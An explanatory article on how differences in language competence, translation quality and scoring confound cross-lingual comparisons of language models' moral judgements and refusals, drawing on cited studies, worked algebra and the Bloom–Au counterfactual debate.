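# Language competence as a confound in comparing model behaviour across languages

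## What can make a model answer differently in another language?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in many languages and can answer in most of them. To study how a model judges moral questions, or which requests it refuses, researchers often give it the same items in several languages and compare the results. A difference in the answers could mean that the model has different values in each language. But its language competence, meaning how well it understands and produces a language, also varies between languages, and poor competence changes answers too. Competence is therefore a confound, a second factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result. A competence control is any part of a study's design that separates failure to understand or express something from a difference in judgement.

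*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 downloadable models in six languages. One of its test sets, UniMoral, pairs moral dilemmas with the choices that native speakers of each language made, so the items didn't need translating and English speakers' verdicts weren't used to judge answers in Hindi. The models matched the native speakers best in English, with a weighted F1 of 0.75. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the relevant cases a classifier finds with how many of the cases it picks out are right.) The score was 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' reasons also differed between languages. Those given by Qwen-3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, were mostly about consequences in five of the languages and mostly about duty in Hindi.

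Farid and colleagues rule out translation as the main cause of this result. They say the emphasis on duty fits earlier work on South Asian moral norms, but they also find that the models' choices track the values of the matching human communities only sparsely. Poor Hindi competence could also explain the result, since a model that misread many of the Hindi dilemmas would match Hindi speakers poorly whatever its values were. The Hindi reasoning was also shorter than the rest, as one would expect from a model that has trouble writing Hindi. Disagreement among native speakers might account for some of the shortfall too, because no model can reliably match the majority where speakers disagree.

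### Five steps from question to score

A study might ask a model, in several languages, whether it was acceptable for a nurse to give a feverish child aspirin without asking the parents. Someone translates the question, the model has to understand it, reach a judgement and write an answer, and then a person or a program scores that answer. Each of these five steps can go wrong in one language but not in another.

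**Translation.** A translator may turn "without asking the parents" into something closer to "against the parents' wishes". This makes the nurse look worse, so a model that condemns the act in the second language is answering a different question. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a study of how models handle court rulings in four languages, lists this among the limits of its comparisons. Three of the four versions of each ruling are machine translations, and severe wording may gain or lose force in translation, which can shrink a difference between languages as easily as enlarge it. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, point out that translation can also make an item harder to read without changing its meaning, for instance by complicating the syntax.

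**Comprehension.** A model can misunderstand even a faithful translation if it loses track of who did what to whom. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, giving very short scenarios to three models and to 40 native speakers in each of 12 languages. In one scenario, John deceives Mary and Lucy is deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. People answered correctly 94% to 98% of the time in every language. On the same yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51% in Japanese. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better. But when a moral question depends on whether Mary was the deceiver or the deceived, a model that gets this backwards will blame the wrong person, and its mistake will look like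 an unusual moral view in a table of results.

**Judgement.** This is the step that the comparison is meant to test. If a model understands a question equally well in two languages and still reaches different conclusions, it does judge differently, but the cause may not be its values. Whether the nurse did wrong depends partly on the fact that aspirin can be dangerous for children with a viral infection, and a model may recall that fact in one language but not in another. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models the same multiple-choice questions in many languages and ranked the answer options by the probability the model gave each one. A correlation of 1 between two languages would mean that the rankings were always identical. The smallest Qwen model averaged 0.28 on reading comprehension and 0.42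 on questions of general knowledge and problem solving. Even the larger models could not retrieve in Yoruba knowledge that they had in other languages. The language in which a model writes out its reasoning also matters. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the reasoning language and the language of the dilemma separately, using English and Chinese, and attribute about twice as much of the variance to the reasoning language.

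A model can represent an answer internally and still fail to put it into words. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined which words models' intermediate layers favoured during a word-translation task across 108 language pairs. Often these layers already represented the right concept, and the model failed at the last stage, when it had to express the concept in the target language. When a request is harmful, such failures can make a model look cautious, because a simple count treats a reply too garbled to help anyone as a request the model did not fulfil. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) call this "incidental non-assistance" in *AfriGuard*, which tested models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages. A judge model rated the language of the replies from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 in English and 8.4 in the African languages, while the much stronger GPT-5.6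 Luna scored 99.0 and 86.2.

**Scoring.** The last failure occurs outside the tested model. A program that searches replies for common phrases of disapproval or refusal will miss them in a language it does not cover. When Azime and colleagues ran an existing multilingual refusal detector on their data, it reached an F1 below 0.70, while one they trained on African languages passed 0.90. Many studies now use a second language model as the judge, which is also weaker in some languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that do so. Most checked the judge against people or reference labels in at least one language, but some checked only in English, where checking is least needed. The review also cites a test of GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages, in which the model tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, especially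 in languages with little training text and in non-Latin scripts. Judge models are also sensitive to the order in which they see two answers.

Scoring may also have affected the Hindi result. Farid and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to classify which ethical framework each piece of reasoning followed, and asked an expert to label 20 English and 20 Hindi texts independently. Llama's average error on the framework scores, which also run from 0 to 1, was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. Errors of that size may not bias the average towards duty, but 20 texts are too few to tell. So the native dilemmas rule out the first of the five steps as an explanation for the Hindi result, but not the other four.

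### Why competence varies between languages

A model's competence in a language depends heavily on how much text in that language its developer collected, and the web has far more text in some languages than in others. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, give July 2026 figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. English was the main language of 40.58% of pages, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%.

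Training sets contain a larger share of English than the web does. About 90% of the documents used to train Meta's Llama 2 were in English. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them. They generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt and counted the languages, on the assumption that the mix would roughly match the training data. For Llama 2, where the true proportions are public, the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). The estimated share of English was far higher for every model they compared than in the web archive Common Crawl.

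Models' performance can differ between languages even on tasks that don't involve values. On school maths problems translated from English, Takase and Honda report that Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% in English and 74.4% in Swahili. Gemma-3-27B did better, with 96.0% and 84.4%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 78.8% in English and 53.2% in Japanese. Different values don't explain Qwen's gap of about 21 points. A study that finds a similar gap between its English and Swahili answers to moral questions has to take this difference in maths performance into account.

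Safety training also relies mostly on English examples. After a model has learned from general text, its developer trains it further to refuse dangerous requests, that is, to decline them because of their content. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes open safety data in other languages as scarce. What a model learns from the English examples does not carry over reliably to other languages, according to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). A model may therefore understand a Hindi request perfectly well and comply because its training never covered refusing in Hindi. This is a real difference in behaviour and not a failure of comprehension, but it would be strange to treat it as evidence that the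 model holds different values in Hindi.

Researchers call languages high-resource or low-resource according to how much text is available for training. Training mixtures are mostly secret, so researchers usually use each language's share of web text as a proxy. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) divide languages into tiers at 1% and 0.1% of Common Crawl. The three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the top tier and 43.9% in the bottom tier.

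| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in the study by Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

Other studies classify languages differently. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, puts Korean and Arabic in its top tier because the leading AI companies put dedicated work into them. It puts Czech and Indonesian in its second tier, although they have more web pages. A 2020 scheme by Joshi and colleagues sorts languages into classes from 0 to 5 by the labelled data available for them, and the review of judge models counts everything up to class 3 as low-resource. Indonesian, with 1.10% of Common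 Crawl, is therefore high-resource by the 1% line, second-tier in M-GATE and low-resource in the review. Comparing "low-resource" results across papers requires checking which languages each paper means.

Mortazavi and colleagues object to the label for another reason, which is that it lumps together different kinds of data shortage. Persian has plenty of raw text, including one cleaned collection of 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). But it has much less labelled data for some tasks, and little preference data, the human ratings of answers that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. If so, a model could read Persian well and still have had little guidance on how to behave in it.

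A language's resource tier only loosely predicts a model's competence in it. Da Silva and Eicher found that comprehension suffered more in the lower resource classes, with a correlation of −0.59 across 16 languages. But in the test by Moskvina and colleagues, GPT-4o did better in Catalan (92%) than in English (82%), and Japanese, a high-resource language on the 1% line, came last for all three models. Similarity to Spanish predicted accuracy better than similarity to English. Researchers who need to know how well a model understands a language have to measure it for that model, preferably on the same items their study uses.

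### How much misunderstanding alone can do

A little algebra shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether each of a long list of actions is acceptable. Let *c* be the share of items that the model understands, *v* the rate at which it approves of the actions in those items, and *g* its approval rate on the rest, the items it has misunderstood. The approval rate that the researcher observes, *p*, is then

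*p* = *cv* + (1 − *c*)*g*

The model's values, as far as such a test can reach them, are in *v*. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose the model approves of 90% of the actions it understands, in any language, and answers at random otherwise, so that *v* = 0.90 and *g* = 0.50. In a language where it understands 95% of the items, the observed approval rate is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 88%. Where it understands 60%, the rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50, or 74%. The rates differ by 14 points even though the model's values are the same in both languages. With 300 items in each language, the gap would be more than four standard errors from zero and therefore significant on any ordinary test. That result would be correct, because the rates do differ, but it wouldn't explain why they differ.

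When *v* and *g* are the same in both languages, the gap equals the difference in *c* multiplied by (*v* − *g*), here 0.35 × 0.40. Misunderstanding therefore moves the observed rate towards *g*, whether *v* is above or below it. On a list of actions that the model nearly always condemns, with *v* = 0.10, the same levels of comprehension give 12% in the stronger language and 26% in the weaker one. The model would then look stricter in its weaker language on the first list and more lenient on the second, and someone could easily mistake this contrast for a cultural difference. Misunderstanding can also hide a real difference. If the model approved of only 75% of the actions it understood in the stronger language, against 90% in the weaker one, the observed rates would both be 74%.

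Could the researcher work backwards from the observed rate? Solving the formula for *v* gives

*v* = (*p* − (1 − *c*)*g*) / *c*

so a good measurement of comprehension is not enough. The researcher also needs *g*, which is harder to come by. The table below shows the values of *v* that fit the two observed rates under different assumptions about *g*.

| Assumed *g* | *v* if *p* = 88% and *c* = 0.95 | *v* if *p* = 74% and *c* = 0.60 |
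|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | impossible (above 1) |
| 0.35 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

In the weaker language, a rate of 74% could come from a model that approves of 90% of what it understands (*v* = 0.90) if *g* is 0.50, or from one that approves of 70% (*v* = 0.70) if *g* is 0.80. If *g* is unknown, *v* can be anywhere from about 0.57 to 1. In the stronger language, not knowing *g* adds almost no uncertainty about *v*, because only one item in twenty depends on *g*.

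The formula simplifies in two ways that matter in practice. It treats understanding as all or nothing, but a model may follow the gist of a story and miss the detail that decides the verdict. Also, *v* covers only the items the model understood, which are likely to be the simpler ones. The model may understand different items in a language it knows less well than in English, so comparing even correct values of *v* could mean comparing verdicts on different sets of items.

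Setting the unknown *g* to one half assumes that a model answers at random when it has not understood a yes-or-no question, and there is little reason to expect that. A model's habits have the most influence on its answer when the content of the question does not determine it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes an experiment that measured one such habit. It gave 45 models 20 harmless choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, once as a neutral question and once as a statement ending in "right?". Depending on the model, the tagged version raised the rate of agreement by as much as 32 points or lowered it by as much as 32. The wording had this effect even though the models presumably understood the question. Many languages have small particles that ask for agreement in the same way, and a translator may add one simply because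 it makes the sentence sound more natural.

If the researcher counts approvals in both cases, a habit of saying yes would push *g* towards 1 on the question "Is this acceptable?" and towards 0 on "Is this wrong?". A preference for the first option makes *g* depend on whether "acceptable" or "unacceptable" is listed first. Single words can also shift *g*. A model that recognises only "steal" in a story about a man who stops a thief may condemn the man, and its *g* would be near 0 across a list full of alarming words.

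These habits may also differ between languages. The same set of assays includes an open request for a single word. In English, the most common answer was "serendipity", which made up 41% of all answers from 44 models. In other languages, the request drew "sky" in Persian and seven Indic languages, "sun" in Russian and Spanish, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. Nothing in the request favoured a particular word, so the models fell back on defaults that varied by language. If their defaults on misunderstood moral questions vary in the same way, approval rates can differ even when comprehension is equal. For example, if *c* is 0.60 and *v* is 0.90 in both of two languages, but *g* is 0.20 in one and 0.80 in the other, the observed approval rates are 62% and 86%.

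## How do we check that a translated question is still the same question?

When we compare answers across languages, we assume that each question kept its meaning in translation. Survey researchers and psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, for example in surveys that ask people in thirty countries whether they trust the police. They developed checks on the translated text and checks on people's answers to it. The checks on answers can reveal problems that no reader of the text noticed.

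### Reading the translation

The best-known check is back-translation. One translator puts the English question into, say, Hindi, and another, who hasn't seen the English, translates it back. The researcher compares the two English texts. If "without asking the parents" comes back as "against the parents' wishes", one of the translators has changed the meaning. The method reveals omissions, wrong words and swapped roles, and the researcher doesn't need to read Hindi to use it.

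The psychologist Richard Brislin did much to make back-translation standard. For *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who together represented ten languages, translated or back-translated a set of essays. Brislin also warned that a poor translation can still produce a good back-translation. Two translators may both rely on a conventional pairing, such as *amigo* and "friend", although the words describe slightly different relationships. A skilled back-translator can work out what a clumsy sentence must have meant and write good English for it. A translation that copies English grammar is especially easy to turn back into English, however odd it sounds to a native speaker. These warnings probably apply more strongly when a language model does the back-translating, because models are good at making sense of garbled text. If the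 same model translates in both directions, it may also make the same mistake each time, so that the back-translation hides the error.

Many survey researchers now prefer a team method called TRAPD, named after its five steps: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Janet Harkness developed it, and the European Social Survey uses it. Two translators work independently, then meet a reviewer, compare their versions line by line and agree on a common one. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements, members of the public try out the result, and the team records its decisions. Comparing the translators' word choices often reveals that the English is ambiguous or that the other language has no close equivalent. But the committee members are educated and know English well, so they may easily follow a stilted sentence because they recognise the English behind it, and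 only the pretest puts the question to people who can't do that.

A cheaper option is to ask native speakers to review the finished translation. They notice unnatural phrasing, the wrong level of formality and words with unwanted associations. Reviewers who see only the Hindi can't tell that it departs from the English, while those who see both know what the sentence is supposed to mean and may overlook an ambiguity. With a large test set, reviewers usually read a sample, which gives a rough estimate of how common errors are but doesn't find the errors outside it. If reviewers find no errors in 50 items drawn at random from 1,000, the true error rate could still be about 6%.

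### Leaving the checking to machines

Few teams can afford a committee to review thousands of questions in ten languages, so researchers often use a language model as the reviewer. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, did this after translating a large body of English text into Spanish. Three judge models rated 500 of the translated documents from 1 to 5 for meaning, fluency and completeness. Claude and Gemini both gave average scores above 4.65 for meaning and above 4.50 for fluency, but GPT's scores were about half a point lower. A study that required an average of 4.5 would probably have accepted these translations with Claude or Gemini as the judge and rejected them with GPT. Scores like these are more useful for ranking translations than for deciding whether one is good enough. Spanish is also an easy case for both translators and judge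 models.

Another automated check uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher computes one embedding for the original and one for the translation, then measures how close they are, usually by cosine similarity. A translation about the wrong subject scores low. However, dropping a "not" from a long story may barely change the score, even though it reverses the question.

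The same similarity score can also mean different things in different languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare the reasoning models wrote in seven languages. With one embedding model, the average similarity of unrelated sentences ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 depending on the language pair, so a fixed pass mark would have been much stricter for some pairs than for others. With another embedding model, the range almost disappeared. Comparing whole answers also hid differences between them. Bilingual readers judged whether 60 English-Chinese and 60 English-Spanish pairs of answers contained equivalent reasoning. Their judgements had no detectable relation to whole-answer similarity (correlations of −0.07 and 0.03), but correlated moderately with a measure that matched the reasoning step by step (0.37 and 0.44). These pairs were not translations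 of one text, so the figures can't be applied directly to translation checks. But a check that uses one embedding per translated story has the same weakness, because the detail that decides the verdict may be a small part of the text.

Another check is to have a second translator produce a new version and run the study again, as researchers did in a comparison of moral judgements in English and Chinese. If the gap between languages remains, it doesn't depend on one translator's choice of words, but it may still depend on something neither translator could avoid. Chinese and Japanese have no articles, for instance, so test questions in those languages may leave open a distinction that English makes with "a" and "the".

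Finally, researchers can repeat the analysis on only the items whose translations pass the strictest filter, as one study of web retrieval did. If the gap disappears on these items, that suggests bad translations caused it, but comprehension failures could also have caused it. Short, simple questions are easier to translate well and easier for a model to understand, so a strict filter tends to remove comprehension failures along with translation errors.

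### Bloom, Au and the philosopher Bier

In the 1980s, psychologists argued over an experiment whose result may have depended on the quality of a translation. Alfred Bloom claimed in *The Linguistic Shaping of Thought* (1981) that Chinese speakers reason less naturally than English speakers about what would have happened if the facts had been different. English marks these counterfactual statements with verb forms ("if it had rained, plants would have grown"), and Chinese verbs have no such forms. Bloom inferred that Chinese speakers lack a ready-made mental pattern for this kind of thought.

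The main evidence came from a story about an invented eighteenth-century philosopher called Bier, who could not read Chinese. If Bier had been able to read it, the story continued, he would have discovered that Chinese philosophers studied the relationships between natural phenomena. He would have been influenced by them, created a new theory that included these relationships, and influenced Western philosophy with it. Readers then saw restatements of these four consequences, marked any that were true and explained their answers. Bloom counted an answer as correct if it rejected all four. According to Bassetti (2021), in *Language and counterfactual reasoning in Chinese, English and ChineseL1-EnglishL2 reasoners*, 97% of American students answered correctly and 63% of Chinese students did. Among Chinese adults who weren't students the figure was 46% in Chinese, and it rose to 86% when Bloom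 later tested some of them in English. (Patricia Cheng's 1985 critique of the book gives 6% in place of 46%.)

Bloom took the improvement in English as proof that the language was responsible, since these people could clearly reason counterfactually. But they would also have done better in English if the Chinese version of the story was hard to follow. Au (1983), *Chinese and English counterfactuals*, tested this explanation using Bloom's story and a new one. Chinese bilinguals had little trouble with either story in either language, provided the wording was idiomatic. People who knew almost no English gave fewer counterfactual answers to one of the stories, but their answers were still mostly counterfactual. Au concluded that mastery of the English verb forms had little to do with counterfactual reasoning in Chinese.

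Back-translation might well have missed the problem with Bloom's text. A back-translator who understood that Bier knew no Chinese would have added "would have" to every sentence, making the English look perfect. Brislin's later rules for writing English that translates well advise avoiding the subjunctive, which is what Bloom wanted to study.

Bloom replied in 1984 that the new experiments had simplified the story and tested people who knew English. The objection about the story has some force, because a rewrite that sounds more natural may also be shorter or state more plainly that the events never happened, which makes it a different test. As the linguist Yan Jiang points out in *Chinese and Counterfactual Reasoning*, neither side had a clear standard for deciding whether a rewrite was still the same test. Both Bloom and Au wrote Chinese sentences that they felt should read as counterfactual,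 without an account of how Chinese expresses counterfactuals.

Feng and Yi (2006), in *What if Chinese had Linguistic Markers for Counterfactual Conditionals?*, tested which Chinese expressions signal a counterfactual. They collected 200 sentences for each of several expressions and asked two native speakers which sentences were counterfactual. The speakers judged 91% of the sentences with *yaobushi* ("had it not been the case that") to be counterfactual, and 83% of those with *zao* ("early"). The particle *le*, which marks a completed action, was a weak signal on its own, at 21%. A second experiment used sentences whose content gave no hint, such as an "if" clause and a consequence with no logical connection. Adding *yaobushi*, *zao* or *le* still made Chinese students more likely to read them as counterfactual. A translator who uses a plain "if" can therefore leave out a signal available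 in Chinese, although Feng and Yi found no Chinese form as widely usable as the English counterfactual.

Gentner and Yeh (2005), in *Reasoning Counterfactually in Chinese*, found that English speakers were more accurate than Chinese speakers only when readers needed the context to tell that a statement was counterfactual. Chinese speakers did better with a premise everyone knows to be false, such as "if antibiotics had never been discovered", than with one about whether a man called Michael had gone out with his girlfriend. The need for context may explain why Chinese speakers had difficulty with some stories and not others.

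Bloom's scoring had a problem that no translation could fix. As Bassetti points out, Bier could have learned about Chinese philosophy without knowing Chinese, because a missionary might have explained it to him. Bloom marked readers wrong when they thought of this, although their reasoning was good. Lardiere (1992), in *On the linguistic shaping of thought*, reported that speakers of Arabic, which does have a counterfactual marker, sometimes refused to engage with such tasks at all. She attributed this to culture, not grammar.

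Most of the follow-up studies found similar performance in the two languages, though few used Bloom's story with comparable readers. Bassetti used it with Chinese speakers born by 1965, who went to school before English was taught there. Participants rated two of the consequences on a five-step scale from "true" to "false", and no answer counted as wrong. The older Chinese speakers rated the last consequence in the chain as more probable than English speakers of the same age did. Bassetti left 48 of the 188 participants out of the main analysis because they wouldn't accept the story's premises. This exclusion could distort the comparison if one group refused more often than the other.

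Bloom's large gap therefore seems to come mostly from his materials and scoring. A smaller difference may be real, but it need not reflect a difference in reasoning. The English text marks every consequence as contrary to fact and the Chinese text doesn't, so a Chinese reader who thinks the last consequence might have happened anyway is answering a more open question.

### When one item behaves differently

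Readers can agree that a translated question is good and still answer it differently because of its wording. For this reason, the International Test Commission, an association for psychological testing, calls for good translators, trials of the translated test, and statistical evidence that its items work in the same way in each population in its *Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests* (second edition, 2017).

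Suppose 200 people answer a questionnaire in English about how strict they are about lying, and 200 others answer a translation. There are ten statements, each with a yes-or-no answer. The last one is "It is wrong to tell a white lie", but the translator has used a word for "lie" that suggests malice. The researcher sorts people by how many strict answers they gave to the other nine statements, and both groups turn out to have the same distribution. In this invented example, these are the people who agree with the tenth statement:

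| Strict answers to the other nine | People in each group | Agree in English | Agree in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) |
| 4–6 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 70 (70%) |
| 7–9 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| All | 200 | 100 (50%) | 135 (67.5%) |

The two groups seem equally strict, yet they differ by 17.5 points on one statement, and the gap appears at every level of strictness. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when people with the same overall attitude have different chances of giving a particular answer depending on their group. A real difference in attitude would change how many people fall in each row, but the two groups would still match within each row. For example, if the second group had 20, 80 and 100 people in the three rows but answered at the English rates, 62% of them would agree overall.

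Measurement invariance is the wider requirement that a whole test relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in each group. For ratings on a numerical scale, a common model of a person's answer to one item is

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *e*

where *η* is the person's attitude, *λ* is how strongly the item reflects it, *τ* is the item's baseline and *e* is random error. Researchers test invariance in stages. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in both groups, metric invariance that each item also has the same *λ*, and scalar invariance that it has the same *τ* as well. Comparing the groups' average attitudes requires scalar invariance, at least for most of the items. A statement that sounds harsher in one language has a different *τ* there, so people with the same attitude give it different ratings.

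These methods compare items with one another, so they can't reveal a bias that all the items share. If the translator made all ten statements harsher, the score on the other nine would shift along with the tenth, and the second group would look stricter. The methods also can't show why an item was flagged, since the cause may be a bad translation, a comprehension failure or a real cultural difference about white lies.

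The statistics are hard to apply to language models because they require many respondents with varied attitudes, usually hundreds. Asking one model the same question 200 times gives 200 samples of one respondent, and even the 13 models that Farid and colleagues tested would be a very small survey. Many of those models also learned from overlapping text, so they are less independent than 13 people would be.

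### How much does rewording change within one language?

Models sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded in English, so even a perfect translation may change them. To measure this effect, researchers can use a paraphrase baseline, in which they reword each question within one language and compare how often the answers change with how often they change after translation. If rewording in English changes a model's verdict on 8% of moral dilemmas, and translation into Hindi changes it on 11%, then rewording alone could account for most of the disagreement between the English and Hindi answers.

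Sun and colleagues built such a baseline for their study of written reasoning. They had mostly compared six models' answers to the same question in different languages, and found that the reasoning often diverged even when both answers were correct. This alone couldn't show that language was responsible, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 reword about 100 English questions from each of three test sets, keeping the meaning but sharing as few words with the original as possible. Without that instruction, a paraphraser tends to copy the question almost verbatim, which would make the baseline divergence too low. Two models then answered both versions. The table gives the average similarity of the reasoning steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

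| Test set | Model | Two English wordings | English and another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX (academic multiple choice) | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| MMLU-ProX | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.609 | 0.543 |
| SciBench (science calculations) | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.695 | 0.562 |
| SciBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.591 | 0.509 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no common sense) | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.615 | 0.575 |
| StrategyQA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.608 | 0.507 |

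Rewording a question in English produced a good deal of divergence, with scores well below 1. Changing the language produced more divergence than rewording did in all six rows and on 272 of the 337 comparable questions. The average difference per question was 0.090.

Their similarity measure might favour pairs in the same language, so before making any paraphrases they estimated how large that bias could be. From this estimate they set a minimum difference of 0.030 for MMLU-ProX and 0.015 for SciBench, and decided to treat anything smaller as no detectable difference. Anyone who chooses a threshold after seeing the data can nearly always find one that their result passes. They also committed to reporting the result either way. All four differences on these two test sets exceeded the thresholds, even after the researchers subtracted the measured bias. They added StrategyQA later and set no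 threshold for it.

The control covers only two models, with one paraphrase per question, and doesn't measure how much the reasoning would vary if a model answered the same question twice with some randomness. It also looks at how models reach correct answers, and two correct solutions may differ harmlessly. A study of moral judgements would need its own baseline for verdicts, preferably in both languages. A model less competent in Hindi may react more strongly to rewording in Hindi than in English, and an English baseline would then understate how much change to expect.

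The wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than the language it is asked in. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures whether a model playing a role such as a customer service agent admits to being an AI when a user asks directly. Fluent speakers of English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French each wrote questions in their own language, so the questions contain no translation errors. Across 17 text models, phrasing accounted for 26% of the variance in disclosure and language for only 1% to 3%. The phrasings came from hundreds of people and differ more than careful paraphrases would, so 26% probably overstates the effect of wording alone. Still, a study that used one phrasing per language could have found a large language effect that came only from its choice of sentences.

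### English that has been to Spain and back

Familiar wording can also affect a score when the model's training text, rather than the question, has been translated. Janeiro and colleagues showed this by training small models from scratch, one on English web text, one on a Spanish translation of it, and one on a version that a model had translated into Spanish and back into English. The two English models' training texts contained the same facts in different words.

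The researchers tested models on multiple-choice questions, using a common scoring method that counts the option whose exact wording has the highest probability as the model's answer. A model can lose points when the correct option is worded in a way it rates as unlikely, even if it would pick the same answer phrased differently. Similarly, someone who learned Portuguese in Brazil, where a bus is an *ônibus*, may find *autocarro*, the word used in Portugal, an unlikely answer. The researchers' alternative, ParaEval, gives each option, right or wrong, up to six phrasings and scores it by the most probable one.

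| Models compared (1 billion parameters) | Test | Gap with one phrasing | Gap with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and back-translated English | ARC-Easy (school science) | 2.3 points | 0.1 |
| English and back-translated English | HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 4.4 | −1.3 |
| English and Spanish | ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| English and Spanish | HellaSwag | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Changing the wording within English produced as large a gap as switching to Spanish on ARC-Easy, and a much larger one on HellaSwag. Without the back-translated model, a reader would probably have attributed the Spanish gap to the language.

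The disappearance of a gap does not by itself prove that two models know the same things, because a less sensitive test would also bring their scores together. That explanation is unlikely for ARC-Easy, where both English models still scored about 70%. The HellaSwag result is less clear, because the original English model fell from 44.5% to 41.5% when the wrong options got better phrasings, while the back-translated model rose from 40.1% to 42.7%. On TriviaQA, where models write short answers, accepting more phrasings reduced the smallest models' English-Spanish gap only from 6.1 points to 4.4. Using a panel of judge models then brought the gaps below 2 points.

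The result matters most for moral studies that use the same scoring method. A researcher might compare the probabilities a model gives to "acceptable" and "unacceptable", then do the same with their Hindi equivalents. If one of the Hindi words is rare or bookish, the model will give it a low probability regardless of its verdict on the act. Studies that let models write out their verdicts avoid this problem, though the wording of the question can still affect those verdicts.

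### Tone, implication and setting

None of the automated checks can establish that two versions have the same tone. English uses "you" for a child, a friend and a judge, but a translator into Korean or Japanese must choose a level of politeness. The request "Tell me how to open this lock" can become curt or deferential in translation while still asking for the same information. A model may respond differently to the curt and deferential versions, even if both get high similarity scores against the English.

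Implications are also hard to preserve. In Bloom's story about Bier, English readers took "would have" to mean that the events never happened. This doesn't strictly follow, but the answer Bloom counted as correct depended on that reading. In the question about the nurse and the aspirin, "without asking the parents" hints that the nurse should have asked. A translator could write "the parents did not know", which reports the same facts without the hint. Back-translation might reveal the change, but someone would still have to decide whether it mattered.

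A translation can also get every word right and still change the situation. In a place where grandparents usually look after a sick child, readers may wonder why the nurse would ask the parents. The translator could replace the parents with the grandparents, so that the nurse again bypasses the person responsible for the child. The International Test Commission's guidelines allow for this kind of change, and people who know both cultures can judge whether it works. But the two groups then read about different people, and a researcher who finds different verdicts has to argue that bypassing a grandmother in one place is the same offence as bypassing a mother in the other.

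## How do we check that the model understood the question?

A model may misunderstand a question even when the translation is good. The most direct check is a comprehension probe, a separate question that tests whether the model understood the item. Researchers can also add items with known correct answers, or set a minimum score and exclude any language in which the model scores below it.

### Asking about the story

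One probe is to give the model a Hindi version of the story about the nurse who gives a feverish child aspirin without asking the parents, then ask for a summary in English. The summary is in English because a model that understood everything might still write a bad one in Hindi. Before reading any summaries, the researcher lists the facts that matter for the verdict: the child had a fever, the nurse gave aspirin, and nobody asked the parents. A person or a judge model then ticks off the facts that each summary contains. Without a list, a scorer may accept a fluent summary that never mentions the parents. Da Silva and Eicher gave their human raters a checklist of facts for the same reason.

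A fact missing from the model's answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have understood it and left it out as unimportant. If the item is a request rather than a story, the researcher can ask the model what the user wants to achieve, as one study of refusals did.

Factual questions about the same story ("Did the nurse ask the parents?") test the details that matter and are easy to score. But a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time, and one that tends to say yes will pass most questions whose answer is yes. So each story needs several questions with different right answers. Some can be questions the story doesn't answer, to catch a model that makes up plausible details.

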